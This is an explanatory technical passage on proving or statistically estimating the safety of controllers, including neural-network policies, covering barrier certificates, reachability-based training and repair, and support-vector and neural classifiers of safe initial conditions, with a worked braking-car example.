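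Without such a formula, engineers usually pick a simple type of function and search for the best one of that type. Suppose they try B = kv − d for the car, so that the boundary of the certified set is the straight line d = kv. The classifier example used the line d = 3v. No start above that line is unsafe, but it still fails as a barrier certificate. A car that starts 91 metres away at 30 m/s is above the line and stops with a metre to spare. After one second, it is 63.5 metres away at 25 m/s, where the line is at 75 metres, so it has crossed the line and violated the third condition.

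To keep any trajectory from crossing the line d = kv, kv must fall at least as fast as the distance d. Braking reduces kv by 5k every second while the car covers v metres, so v can't exceed 5k anywhere on the line. The best choice within the rectangle is close to k = 4.5, and 37% of starts lie above that line. The starts above d = 3v are also all safe and make up 55% of the rectangle, while the true safe set makes up 70%. A simple shape misses some safe starts because it doesn't fit the safe set's boundary, and a certificate misses more because trajectories must also never leave the shape.

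The form of a Lyapunov function limits which starting states can be proved to converge. A common choice is a quadratic function, because standard optimisation methods can check its conditions if the system is simple enough. Its regions are ellipses, so it can't prove convergence from states outside the largest ellipse that meets the conditions, even when the system does converge from them. Engineers can get more flexible shapes by using a neural network as the certificate, but then they have a second network to verify. Kresse and colleagues say that, in general, a certificate replaces questions about whole trajectories with questions about single steps, but somebody has to find the certificate and then check it.

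### Training a policy that can be proved safe

All the methods so far take the policy as given. A verifier can compute very loose bounds even for a safe policy, so some teams train policies to be easier to verify.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) builds the reachability calculation into training. If the computed box after k steps overlaps the unsafe set, training adds a penalty that depends on the overlap. Training starts with k = 1 and raises k in stages, while continuing to retrain on starting regions that came close to failing at earlier stages. When one policy can't cover all the starting regions, the method fine-tunes more policies for the remaining ones and selects which policy to use by initial condition.

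In a lane-following task, policies from five other methods that train for safety without proof all stayed safe for 500 steps from more than 99.9% of ten million sampled starts. Yet the verifier could prove them safe from every start for at most eight steps, compared with 80 for the new method's policy. Since the other policies rarely failed, most of that difference is in what could be proved, not in how safely the policies behaved. The longer proof came with a lower reward, 214 compared with 383 for the best of the others. In the remaining four tasks, the rewards were broadly similar.

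In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) focus on sensor noise. During training, they replace each measured state with the set of all readings the noise could produce, compute a set that encloses the resulting actions, and penalise the size of that enclosing set. The policy learns to respond less sharply to small changes in its input, so the sets in a later proof grow more slowly. The team could verify these policies under noise up to nine times larger than other policies could tolerate.

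Verification was also much faster. In a navigation task, the verification program CORA needed 423 seconds for a conventionally trained policy and 2 seconds for the new one. All four programs tested could verify the new policy, but two couldn't verify the conventional one. Training against simulated attacks, a common way to make policies robust, did not improve the provable results. However, Wendl and colleagues' most robust policies are cautious, and their simulated drone climbed to its target height more slowly.

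### Repairing a policy that fails

Retraining a controller after a failed proof can change its policy everywhere and introduce new failures. Blocking only the last action before a crash is often too late, because a car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop. In that case, the repair has to change an earlier decision.

ReachECO, a repair method by Kresse and colleagues, runs a forward analysis until some box of states may enter the unsafe set at the next step, and then tries other actions from that box. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for two steps, and so on. Repairs for different failures can conflict, so a solver looks for one set of actions that satisfies all of them. The forward analysis then resumes from the earliest step the changes affect.

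Kresse and colleagues' method relies on an unusual kind of policy, a network built from small lookup tables that divides the state space into cells and gives one fixed action for each cell. The analysis therefore doesn't need to bound the network's output, and changing the action in one cell doesn't change the action in any other.

The first test used a cruise controller that must not hit a car ahead. Before repair, between 12% and 33% of sampled runs ended in a collision, depending on the training run. Repair and verification took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the set of unsafe states. The proof holds for unlimited time because the newly computed set of states eventually lay entirely inside the previous one, so no new states could appear later. The starting region excluded states from which even full braking would not prevent a collision.

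Spacecraft docking was harder. The team had to follow the sets for more than 850 steps, until every trajectory reached the dock. One policy needed no changes. Another had failed in 24% of sampled runs from the starting region, and repairing it changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Repair and proof took between 15 and 65 minutes. Kresse and colleagues report that no entrant in a 2025 verification competition certified the whole starting region of this benchmark, even for 40 steps. But they trained their own policies instead of verifying the competition's network, so their results don't show that the competition's network can be verified.

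### Where proofs stop

The following table gives the size and horizon of the main proofs. It also gives the horizon in time where the sources state the length of a step.

| System | State variables | Certified horizon | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 2 | 50 steps (3.3 s) | Tran and colleagues |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 steps (5 s) | Tran and colleagues |
| Lane following | 3 | 80 steps | Wu and colleagues |
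| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 steps | Wu and colleagues |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 50 steps (1 s) | Wu and colleagues |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | 15 steps (0.3 s) | Wu and colleagues |
| Cruise control behind a steady car | 2 | unlimited | Kresse and colleagues |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | until docked, over 850 steps (14 min) | Kresse and colleagues |
| Car steering past two obstacles | 4 | until past the obstacles | Kresse and colleagues |

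The proofs that cover long horizons are all for systems with at most four state variables. For a drone with twelve, the proof covers less than a third of a second of flight. Wu and colleagues also simulated the drone for 500 steps, far beyond the proved horizon, and it stayed safe from every starting state they sampled.

More frequent decisions usually improve control, but they make safety harder to prove because they add steps to every second, and each step adds approximation error. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues cite earlier work on the taxiing aircraft in which raising the control frequency shrank the region that could be proved safe. Their own method treats the controller as acting continuously. It replaces the network in each cell with a linear rule plus enough uncertainty to cover the difference between the two.

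Every proof in the table also needs the plant in a form that a program can analyse. Wu and colleagues model the cars and drones with small ReLU networks, which have two layers of at most 16 units, so their proofs are about those networks. Kresse and colleagues worked out separate bounds on the motion of each of their three systems. Physics engines are much harder to analyse this way because contacts and collisions change the motion abruptly. Wendl and colleagues note that existing verification programs don't support the dynamics of MuJoCo, the engine behind many reinforcement-learning benchmarks. They could test their policy for MuJoCo's simulated one-legged hopping robot with random noise and deliberate attacks, but they could not prove a bound on its worst case.

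## How can verification be turned into classifying initial conditions?

An engineer can run a physics engine from any chosen start and see whether the robot falls, even when no verification program can analyse the engine. In 2016, Kozarev and colleagues treated each such run as one labelled example, which turned questions about reachable sets and regions of attraction into classification problems. The answer comes with quantified confidence instead of certainty, but the plant's equations no longer have to belong to one of the families that certificate methods can handle.

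The idea developed alongside work on certificates. Some searches for Lyapunov functions already relied on simulation. A program fixed the type of function, ran the closed loop from many initial conditions, and used the outcomes to find the largest region that could be certified with a function of that type. *Data-Driven Methods for Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Quindlen, 2018), a doctoral thesis by one of the four authors, describes the classifier as a companion to these searches that would show where their estimates were too conservative. The classifier learns the region directly from the simulation runs, without using a Lyapunov function.

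### The case studies

Kozarev and colleagues demonstrated the method on nonlinear aircraft models, reinforcement-learning problems and model reference adaptive controllers. For this type of adaptive controller, engineers choose a simple reference model that behaves as they want the plant to behave, and the controller keeps adjusting its estimates of the plant's unknown parameters so that the plant follows the model. These adjustments make the closed loop nonlinear even if the plant is linear. Stability proofs for such controllers mostly use quadratic Lyapunov functions, which can badly underestimate the safe set.

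Analysts already had a well-developed alternative for aircraft, sum-of-squares optimisation. A program shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares of other polynomials, and it can use this technique to search for a Lyapunov function. The equations of motion must also be polynomials, so Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011) built a polynomial model of NASA's Generic Transport Model aircraft in *Nonlinear Region of Attraction Analysis for Flight Control Verification and Validation*. The regions estimated this way still tend to be too small, a weakness that Zolotas and Tsourdos (2024) were still trying to reduce. *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) avoids the polynomial restriction by estimating the region for a scale aircraft from simulated trajectories.

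A ReLU policy doesn't fit the polynomial approach either, because max(0, z) is not a polynomial. Training by trial and error also doesn't produce a Lyapunov function along with the policy. A method that needs only runs of the system is therefore attractive for reinforcement learning.

The fullest account of the procedure is in Quindlen's thesis and an earlier paper. In *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) report that the 2016 work used support vector machines, a common type of classifier, and very large sets of randomly chosen initial conditions. The 2017 tests use an oscillator and two adaptive controllers, with two to four quantities varying from run to run. None of these systems contains a neural network, so the error rates can't be applied to something like a walking robot.

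### From a requirement to a label

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Write down the requirement in a form that lets a program judge any finished run.
2. Choose the region of starts to cover.
3. Simulate the closed loop from a sample of starts in that region.
4. Label each start +1 if its run met the requirement and −1 if it did not.
5. Fit a classifier to the labelled starts.
6. Simulate some fresh starts and count how often the classifier is wrong.

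Engineers have long tested controllers in simulation, usually to estimate an overall failure rate through random testing or to find a single run that violates the requirement, using falsification tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo. Quindlen points out that these tools may keep finding the same failure even when they start the search in different places. A classifier instead predicts which initial conditions across the whole region lead to runs that satisfy the requirement.

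For the braking car, the requirement is that d stays above zero. Many real requirements also involve timing, and for these Quindlen uses temporal logic, a notation for stating when a condition must hold. The expression □[a,b] P means that P holds at every moment from time a to time b, and ◇[a,b] P means that P holds at some moment in that interval. These can be combined with "and" (∧), "or" and "not". A requirement that the car never reaches the obstacle and comes to rest within six seconds becomes

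□[0,6] (d > 0) ∧ ◇[0,6] (v = 0).

One of the adaptive-control tests had a more complicated requirement. The plant's position had to lie between 0.7 and 1.3 at some point from 2 to 3 seconds into the run, lie between 1.1 and 1.7 at some point from 12 to 13 seconds, and stay between −1.6 and −1.2 for a fifth of a second around 22.5 seconds. Ordinary barrier certificates don't cover requirements like this, but once the run is finished, a program can check them just by looking up the position at those times. The label is −1 if any part of the requirement fails.

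The source of the label is called the oracle. It is usually a simulator with a checking program, but Quindlen and colleagues note that it can also be closed software or a person who watches and judges each run.

A label of +1 or −1 leaves out the margin of success or failure. A car that starts 91 metres away at 30 m/s stops with one metre to spare, and a car that starts 100 metres away at 10 m/s stops with 90 metres to spare, yet both get +1. When the oracle can also measure the margin, Quindlen's thesis fits a different kind of model to it, one that gives a confidence for each prediction.

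The region of starts covers everything that can differ between runs but stays fixed within one. For an aircraft, this might include the initial altitude and airspeed, the weight and the centre of gravity. Quindlen also allows design choices as coordinates, such as the time delay in the control loop, in which case the classifier shows how much delay the system can tolerate. The limits of the region must be known in advance, and the basic method assumes that a given start always leads to the same outcome. With random gusts or sensor noise, a start has a probability of success instead of a label, and Quindlen develops separate models for that case.

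### Fitting the boundary

Several kinds of classifier would work, including decision trees and random forests. Quindlen and colleagues chose the support vector machine because it can handle labelled data of almost any shape without special adjustment.

In the simplest case, a straight line separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones. Many lines can usually do this, and a support vector machine picks the one with the widest gap between it and the nearest examples. Here θ is a start, θⱼ is the j-th simulated start, yⱼ is its label, and w·θ + b = 0 is the line. Training minimises ½‖w‖² while requiring yⱼ(w·θⱼ + b) ≥ 1 for every example. The gap on each side is 1/‖w‖, so a smaller w means a wider gap.

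Few safe sets have straight boundaries. The standard remedy is to describe each start by many extra coordinates, each a nonlinear function of the original ones, and to separate the examples with a flat surface in this larger space. The flat surface corresponds to a curved boundary in the original region. The program never has to compute the extra coordinates, because the calculation uses only a measure of similarity between pairs of starts, called a kernel. With the Gaussian kernel that Quindlen and colleagues use, the result is

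H(θ) = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ κ(θⱼ, θ) + b, where κ(θⱼ, θ) = exp(−‖θⱼ − θ‖²/γ²).

The classifier labels θ safe if H(θ) is positive and unsafe if it is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- κ(θⱼ, θ) is the similarity between the new start and the j-th simulated one. It is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
- γ is the width of the kernel. At a distance of γ the similarity has fallen to 0.37.
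- αⱼ is the weight of the j-th example, which training determines. Many examples get a weight of zero and drop out of the sum. The others are the support vectors.
- b is a constant that raises or lowers the whole function.

Each safe support vector raises the value of H around it, and each unsafe one lowers it. The boundary is the set of points where H = 0.

Training chooses the weights that maximise

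Σⱼ αⱼ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ κ(θᵢ, θⱼ),

subject to 0 ≤ αⱼ ≤ C and Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ = 0. The cap C limits the influence of any single example. A low cap produces a smoother boundary that may leave a few training examples on the wrong side. Engineers can also set a higher cap for unsafe examples than for safe ones, which makes the hollows deeper and moves the boundary into safe territory. This reduces false-safe errors at the cost of more false-unsafe ones.

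A quadratic Lyapunov function can only certify an ellipse. Higher-degree polynomials allow more complicated shapes, but the user has to choose the degree before the search, and the number of coefficients rises quickly. A general polynomial of degree six has 28 coefficients in two variables and 18,564 in twelve. The support vector machine has no fixed degree and can use more terms when there are more runs. If the safe set has a dent, a hole or a separate island, simulated runs that start there add terms that reproduce that shape. The classifier only predicts how a run will turn out, so the car can cross the boundary on its way to a safe stop, which a certificate would not allow.

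### Six starts for the braking car

Six labelled starts are enough to fit a boundary for the car by hand. Speed and distance have different units, so they need rescaling first. Dividing speed by 15 m/s and distance by 50 metres turns the rectangle of starts into a square with sides of length 2. The kernel width γ is 1, and the cap C is high enough to have no effect.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Label | Weight α |
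|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 10 | +1 | 2.42 |
| 20 | 25 | 40 | −1 | 3.13 |
| 30 | 25 | 90 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | 75 | 10 | +1 | 0 |
| 20 | 75 | 40 | +1 | 3.13 |
| 30 | 75 | 90 | −1 | 2.42 |

The weights follow from the condition that H equals the label at each support vector. The starts are arranged symmetrically, so the supports at 10 m/s and 30 m/s share one weight, p, and the two at 20 m/s share another, q. The constant b is zero. At the start with 10 m/s and 25 metres, the condition becomes 0.938p − 0.405q = 1. At the start with 20 m/s and 75 metres, it becomes −0.405p + 0.632q = 1. The solution is p ≈ 2.42 and q ≈ 3.13. The other two starts have H values of +1.75 and −1.75, which are further from the boundary than required, so their weights are zero.

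To classify a new start, say 40 metres away at 15 m/s, add up the contributions of the four support vectors in the order of the table:

H = 1.98 − 2.56 + 1.72 − 0.55 = 0.59.

The value is positive, so the classifier labels the start safe. This is correct, since the car needs 22.5 metres to stop.

The whole boundary is an S-shaped curve. At 15 m/s it lies at 22.5 metres, almost exactly where it should. At 20 m/s it lies at 50 metres instead of 40, and at 25 m/s at about 77 instead of 62.5. Below about 13 m/s the classifier labels every start safe, and above about 27 m/s it labels every start unsafe. The classifier is wrong on about 9% of the rectangle, with false-unsafe errors on 6% and false-safe errors on 3%. The straight line d = 1.5v was wrong on about 11%, with false-safe errors on 9%.

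H misclassifies two other starts. A car 5 metres away at 12 m/s needs 14.4 metres to stop and crashes, but H is +0.27, so this is a false-safe error. A car 70 metres away at 25 m/s needs 62.5 metres and stops in time, but H is −0.22, so this is a false-unsafe error. The first error occurs because the slowest unsafe start among the original six had a speed of 20 m/s, so the data had no example of a slower car crashing. Without the formula for the stopping distance, the engineer would need fresh runs to discover these errors.

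Adding both starts to the training data and refitting the classifier would put them on the correct side of the boundary. But they could then no longer be used as a test, so measuring the new classifier's error would take more runs. Quindlen describes the same dilemma for real systems, where every run engineers set aside for testing could have improved the classifier instead.

### The policy as a black box

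This procedure doesn't use the policy's weights, because the classifier receives only the outcome of each run. The classification problem has the same form whether the policy is a network with a hundred weights, a network with a million, a lookup table, or hand-written code, although the larger network may take longer to run.

How hard the classification problem is depends on how many quantities vary between initial conditions, and these can be far fewer than the state variables. Suppose a humanoid always begins from the same standing posture, and only its payload and the friction of the floor vary. Its state may have dozens of components, but the classifier has two inputs. A certificate, as Quindlen notes, must be a function of the state as well as of the varying quantities, so having few varying quantities doesn't simplify it in the same way.

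Engineers can also use their most detailed simulator, or a physical prototype, instead of a model simplified to make a proof possible. Quindlen illustrates the danger of simplified models with Helios, a light and flexible uncrewed NASA aircraft that broke apart. One root cause was that nobody had verified its control system on a nonlinear model that included the interactions between the aircraft's subsystems and the effects of the weather. Engineers had relied on linear methods, which did not predict the failure. However, a single run of a detailed simulator can take several minutes, and engineers can then do only a small number of runs.

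The engineer gives up soundness. A classifier has information only at the simulated starts, and between them it relies on the assumption that similar starts have similar outcomes. If unsafe starts fill a pocket that covers a thousandth of the region, 500 random runs will miss it about 61% of the time. The classifier will then probably label the pocket safe, like its surroundings.

Quindlen points out that the size of H indicates how far a start is from the predicted boundary, but not whether any simulated start lies nearby. A start in a large gap in the training data can therefore appear safe by a wide margin.

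A black-box method also gives engineers little help in fixing a policy. It can show that the policy fails from fast starts at medium distances, but not which part of the network is responsible. If engineers retrain the policy, they have to simulate the starts again.

### Comparison with analytical certificates

In his most direct comparison of the two methods, Quindlen trained a support vector machine on 633 simulated runs from a search for a quadratic certificate, then scored both the classifier and the certificate on a grid of 77,284 initial conditions. The system was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test case with two state variables, in a version where trajectories that start inside a certain region converge to the origin and those that start outside it diverge.

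| Method | Wrong overall | Unsafe starts labelled safe | Safe starts labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.48% | 203 of 21,962 | 166 of 55,322 |
| Quadratic certificate | 11.44% | 0 of 21,962 | 8,842 of 55,322 |

The certificate left out 16% of the safe starts, while the classifier left out only 0.3%. But the classifier also labelled almost 1% of the unsafe starts as safe, an error that a valid certificate never makes. The classifier's map is much more useful to a designer who wants to know roughly which starts a controller can handle, though an operator who can't tolerate a single failure may prefer the certificate's smaller region.

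The fitted classifier needed only 31 of the 633 runs as support vectors. Quindlen also estimated its error by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The estimate was 0.153%, a third of the error on the grid and about one wrong label among the 633 runs. Accuracy was harder to judge from these runs because the certificate search had picked their starts, so they were not a random sample of the region.

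The oscillator example also favours the classifier, because the quadratic certificate was deliberately chosen to be poor. Quindlen and colleagues show that a polynomial of degree six follows the true boundary closely, so an engineer who knew to use that degree would lose very little by insisting on a proof.

Their first adaptive controller had to keep the position of a plant with two unknown parameters within one unit of the reference model for 40 seconds. The theory behind the controller proves that the tracking error eventually goes to zero, but the error can exceed one unit before then. The only known type of certificate was quadratic, and it excluded 35% of the safe set.

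A support vector machine, trained mostly on runs that a program selected to improve the fit, misclassified 2.58% of a grid of 36,400 parameter settings. It labelled unsafe settings as safe on 1.30% of the grid. Quindlen and colleagues then penalised errors on unsafe examples five times as heavily as errors on safe ones, which eliminated these false-safe errors on the grid but raised the total error to 9.50%. That total is a share of all settings, while the certificate's 35% is a share of the safe ones, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The result on the grid is also not a proof, because the classifier could still label an unsafe setting between the grid points as safe.

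The second adaptive controller had to meet the timed requirement described above, using an actuator with limited force. The two plant parameters, the initial position and the force limit all varied. Quindlen and colleagues could not compute a certificate for this system. Over 100 repetitions, a classifier trained on 500 selected runs misclassified an average of about 5% of a grid of 1.285 million settings.

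All of these comparisons are with polynomial certificates, and they predate most of the work on proofs for neural-network policies. Certificates can also be combined with learning from runs. *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) uses data to construct certificates for properties such as safety and reachability.

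## Which simulations should train the classifier, and how accurate does it get?

Most randomly sampled starts have an obvious outcome. A car 90 metres from the obstacle at 5 m/s stops in time, and a car 10 metres away at 25 m/s crashes. Simulating either adds little once the training data contain a few similar runs. The most useful runs start near the boundary of the safe set, but few random starts fall there. Only about 4% of the starts in the braking car's rectangle lie within two metres of the curve d = v²/10.

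At a fixed speed of 20 m/s, for example, the boundary is a single distance, 40 metres. An engineer who doesn't know it can find it by bisection, which means simulating the middle of the range, keeping the half in which the outcome changes, and repeating. Ten runs of bisection locate the boundary to within 10 centimetres. Ten random runs leave an average gap of about 18 metres between the farthest crash and the nearest safe stop, and narrowing that gap to 10 centimetres would take about 2,000 runs.

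When several quantities vary, the boundary is a curve or a surface, and plain bisection no longer works. Quindlen and colleagues achieve a similar reduction in simulations with active learning, which uses the current classifier to choose where to simulate next.

### Choosing the next run

The procedure begins by fitting a support vector machine to 50 simulation runs. It then scores every unsimulated starting point on a fine grid, simulates the one with the best score, adds the result to the training data and refits the classifier. It repeats these steps until the budget of runs is used up.

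The score estimates how much a new run would change the classifier. Suppose a new start θ with label y joins the training data with a weight of zero. The training objective then rises with that weight at the rate

1 − y·H(θ),

where H is the current classifier's output. If the run ends as predicted and H is at least 1 in size, the rate is zero or negative. The new example keeps its zero weight, and the run has changed nothing. The rate is highest when the classifier is confident and wrong.

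The true label y is unknown before the simulation runs, so Quindlen and colleagues substitute the predicted label, which is the sign of H. The score becomes 1 − |H(θ)|, which is highest where H is closest to zero. They therefore simulate the start nearest the current boundary, as measured by H.

For example, the classifier fitted by hand to six starts of the braking car gave H = 0.59 for a car 40 metres away at 15 m/s, 0.27 for one 5 metres away at 12 m/s, and −0.22 for one 70 metres away at 25 m/s. If these were the only candidates, the rule would pick the last. That car stops in time, so the prediction was wrong. Refitting with this seventh example moves the boundary at 25 m/s from about 77 metres to about 49, which overshoots the true value of 62.5. Another run near the new boundary, from 50 metres at the same speed, would end in a crash and move the boundary back up.

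The substitution treats the prediction as correct, so the score gives low priority to regions where the classifier is confidently wrong. If the first 50 runs all miss an isolated pocket of unsafe starts, later runs may never go there, whereas random sampling would always have some chance of hitting it.

Refitting after every run is slow, and it leaves most of a computer cluster idle. A second version of the algorithm therefore picks ten starts at a time. The ten best scores would often belong to near-identical starts, so each choice after the first also carries a penalty for similarity to those already in the batch. The program picks the start that minimises

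0.7·|H(θ)| + 0.3·(highest similarity to a start already chosen),

with similarity measured by the same kernel that the classifier uses.

### Active and random sampling at equal budgets

Quindlen and colleagues compared this procedure with random sampling on the oscillator and the two adaptive controllers described earlier. In all three cases active sampling ended with a lower average error, and its results varied less between repetitions. On the oscillator, 100 runs were enough to match the true boundary closely.

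The hardest case was the controller with the timed requirement and four varying quantities. After training on 500 runs, which cover only 0.04% of the grid, the classifier misclassified 5.17% of the grid with active sampling and 9.16% with random sampling, averaged over 100 repetitions. Active sampling gave a modest improvement, with about 44% fewer errors.

The count of 500 also excludes the runs needed to measure the error. Cross-validation, which reuses the training runs, is unreliable under active sampling. On the oscillator, the cross-validated error rose as the classifier improved, because a growing share of the runs lay near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. A separate set of random test runs solved this problem. In the four-variable case, its average error estimate was 5.15%, almost exactly the true figure.

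### Classifying every state of a system

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues trained neural networks for a closely related task in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018). A hybrid system usually changes continuously but can also jump between modes, as a car does when its cruise control switches from accelerating to braking. Phan and colleagues classify every state of such a system, including states outside the intended starting region, because a disturbance can put the system there.

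They call a state "positive" if the system can reach an unsafe state from it within the time limit, so their false negatives are false-safe errors. Quindlen and colleagues use the terms the other way round, so in their work a false-safe error is a false positive.

The labels come from two kinds of oracle. For deterministic systems, a simulator is enough. It detects when a trajectory enters the unsafe set, even if the violation is brief and falls between two time steps. Some hybrid systems can evolve in more than one way from the same state, so one safe run does not show that the state is safe. For these, Phan and colleagues use dReal, a solver that can prove that no trajectory from a given state reaches the unsafe set. If that proof fails, they use dReal to try to prove that some trajectory does. Both attempts can fail because the solver works only to a chosen precision. The team planned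 to label such states unsafe, but none arose in their tests.

They also compare three ways to choose the states:

- Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance.
- Balanced sampling collects equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.
- Dynamics-aware sampling runs the system from its normal starting region and favours the states that it visits often.

Balanced sampling matters when unsafe examples are rare. If one state in 1,000 leads to a failure, uniform sampling needs 1,000 runs on average to find each unsafe example. Phan and colleagues instead pick a state inside the unsafe set and simulate backward in time by reversing the sign of every rate of change and undoing each jump between modes. Any state this backward simulation reaches outside the unsafe set is an unsafe starting state, because running forward from it leads back to the failure.

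If the braking car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, simulating backward in time from the impact adds 5 m/s to its speed every second and moves it away from the obstacle. Two seconds before the impact, it was travelling at 20 m/s and was 30 metres away. Stopping from that speed takes 40 metres, so that starting state is unsafe, and the backward simulation found it without trial and error.

Backward simulation requires that a program can run the system in reverse. Phan and colleagues note that this becomes impractical when a jump is easy to compute forward but hard to invert. A simulated robot that falls and comes to rest poses a similar problem, because many falls can end in the same position.

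### Accuracy on six systems

The main classifier was a small network with three hidden layers of ten units each. Training it on 20,000 labelled states took between 2 and 19 seconds. The table below shows its results with uniform sampling, measured on fresh states. The last column is a share of all test states, both safe and unsafe.

| System | State variables | Unsafe event | Training states | Accuracy | False-safe errors |
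|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | leans more than 45° | 20,000 | 99.98% | 0 |
| Spiking neuron | 2 | voltage drops below its resting range | 20,000 | 99.81% | 0.10% |
| Cruise control | 3 | speed falls 1 m/s below target | 20,000 | 99.95% | 0.01% |
| Quadcopter | 7 | hits the ground | 20,000 | 99.83% | 0.10% |
| Engine air-fuel control | 5, plus a controller | fuel mixture off by more than 50% | 20,000 | 96.68% | 1.28% |
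| Engine air-fuel control | 5, plus a controller | fuel mixture off by more than 50% | 1,000,000 | 99.25% | 0.33% |
| Helicopter | 29 | hits the ground | 20,000 | 98.49% | 0.84% |
| Helicopter | 29 | hits the ground | 1,000,000 | 99.92% | 0.04% |

Phan and colleagues report that the best classifier for each system had an accuracy between 99.25% and 99.98% and a false-safe rate between zero and 0.33%. Those ranges include the two systems that needed fifty times as much data. On a single processor, generating a million labels takes about 17 minutes if each run takes a millisecond, but almost two years if each run takes a minute.

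The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard it is to train an accurate classifier. The helicopter has 29, yet with equal data its classifier did better than the one for the engine, whose equations are strongly nonlinear. The shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe states seems to matter more.

The choice of classifier also affected accuracy on the two hard systems. With 20,000 training states, a support vector machine reached 95.58% on the helicopter and 92.26% on the engine, several points below the network. Copying the label of the nearest training state gave only 67% and 71%. Twenty thousand states are far too few to fill a 29-dimensional space, so a classifier does well there only if it finds a pattern that also holds between the training states.

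Adding unknown constants to a model makes the task harder in a similar way. Phan and colleagues let up to five constants of the neuron model vary by 50% in either direction and kept the training set at 110,000 states. Accuracy was at least 99.7% with one or two varying constants and about 98% with three to five.

No sampling scheme was clearly better than the others, probably because the team drew the training and test states from the same distribution each time. The test distribution had a large effect in one case. The classifier made no errors on states that the engine visits in normal operation, even though it was trained on only 20,000 examples. The engine apparently seldom enters the states that are hard to classify. For cruise control, accuracy instead fell from 99.95% to 99.14%.

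None of the six systems has a learned controller. The pendulum's controller is a fixed formula with a few cases, the cruise control and the engine use standard feedback controllers, and the neuron has no controller. These accuracies may therefore not carry over to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, whose safe set could have a far more irregular boundary.

### What an error rate counts

Suppose a classifier for the braking car puts the boundary at d = v²/11 instead of v²/10. It mislabels only the strip between the two curves. The area is 818 under the learned curve and 900 under the true one, so the strip covers 82 of the rectangle's 3,000 units, and the classifier is 97.3% accurate.

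Every start in the strip is unsafe, and the classifier calls every one of them safe. One can express the same errors as three different rates:

- 2.7% of all starts;
- 3.75% of the starts that the classifier calls safe;
- 9.1% of the starts that end in a collision.

The second rate applies to an operator who switches the policy on whenever the classifier labels a start safe, provided that starts are spread evenly over the rectangle. The third rate is the share of dangerous starts that the classifier misses.

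Phan and colleagues report false-safe states as a share of all states, the definition that gives the lowest number. Half of the states in their balanced data are unsafe, so the miss rate among unsafe states is twice the published figure. For the engine with 20,000 training states, the published 0.86% becomes 1.7%. With uniform sampling, the gap between the two rates can be much larger. If only 1% of states are unsafe, a useless classifier that labels every state safe has an accuracy of 99% and a false-safe rate of 1%, although it misses every unsafe state.

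The size of the test set also affects how reliable a measured error rate is. A rate of 0.10% on 10,000 test states comes from ten errors, and a rate of zero means only that no errors occurred on the tested states. Phan and colleagues therefore add confidence intervals to their results.

### Making the classifier more cautious

If the car's classifier put its boundary at v²/9 instead of v²/11, it would mislabel 3.3% of the rectangle, slightly more than before. But all of these errors would be false-unsafe, so it would never label a start that ends in a collision as safe. An engineer who doesn't know the true curve has to decide from test runs how far to move the boundary.

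The simplest way to reduce false-safe errors is to lower the classifier's threshold. The networks of Phan and colleagues output a number between 0 and 1, and normally a state counts as unsafe if the output is at least 0.5. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier call more states unsafe. For the neuron, a threshold of 0.32 cut the false-safe rate from 0.10% to 0.05% and lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. A threshold of 0.06 removed all the false-safe errors found in testing but lowered accuracy by 0.37 points. The method helped less for the engine, where a threshold of 0.34 reduced the false-safe rate from 0.33% to 0.21%. About two-thirds of the errors remained, so the network's output for those states must have been below 0.34, well under the usual threshold of 0.5.

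Moving the threshold requires no new training or runs, but it shifts the whole boundary, including parts that were already correct. A threshold chosen on one set of test states must also be confirmed on a fresh set.

A support vector machine can get the same effect from a heavier penalty on unsafe training examples. This method removed the false-safe errors for the first adaptive controller. Quindlen and colleagues advise applying the penalty only after active sampling has finished. A cautious boundary lies inside the safe set, away from the true boundary, so a program that samples near it would run simulations in the wrong place. On their independent test set, the penalty reduced the false-safe rate from 2.80% to zero but raised the total error from 4.44% to 9.60%.

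The third method searches for false-safe errors and retrains the network on them. Phan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate states, favours those where the network's output differs most from the true label, and combines and alters them to produce new candidates. They add every false-safe error it finds to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat the search until it finds no more errors. Scoring a candidate requires its true label, so the search itself calls the oracle many times.

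This worked well for the neuron, the quadcopter and the helicopter. The number of errors found fell from hundreds or thousands to zero within five to ten rounds, and false-unsafe errors increased only slightly. The engine was again harder to improve. Each round found about 70 new errors, and after 150 rounds the false-safe rate had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15%, while false-unsafe errors had grown from 0.48% to 2.89%. After tuning, the false-safe rates across the six systems ranged from zero to 0.15%.

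Phan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the process eventually removes every false-safe error with high probability. One assumption is that the search always finds an error if one exists, which a genetic algorithm can't guarantee. They acknowledge that the assumptions may be hard to guarantee in practice. A search that finds no errors is good evidence that errors are rare or hard to find, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

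### Learned regions in 2026

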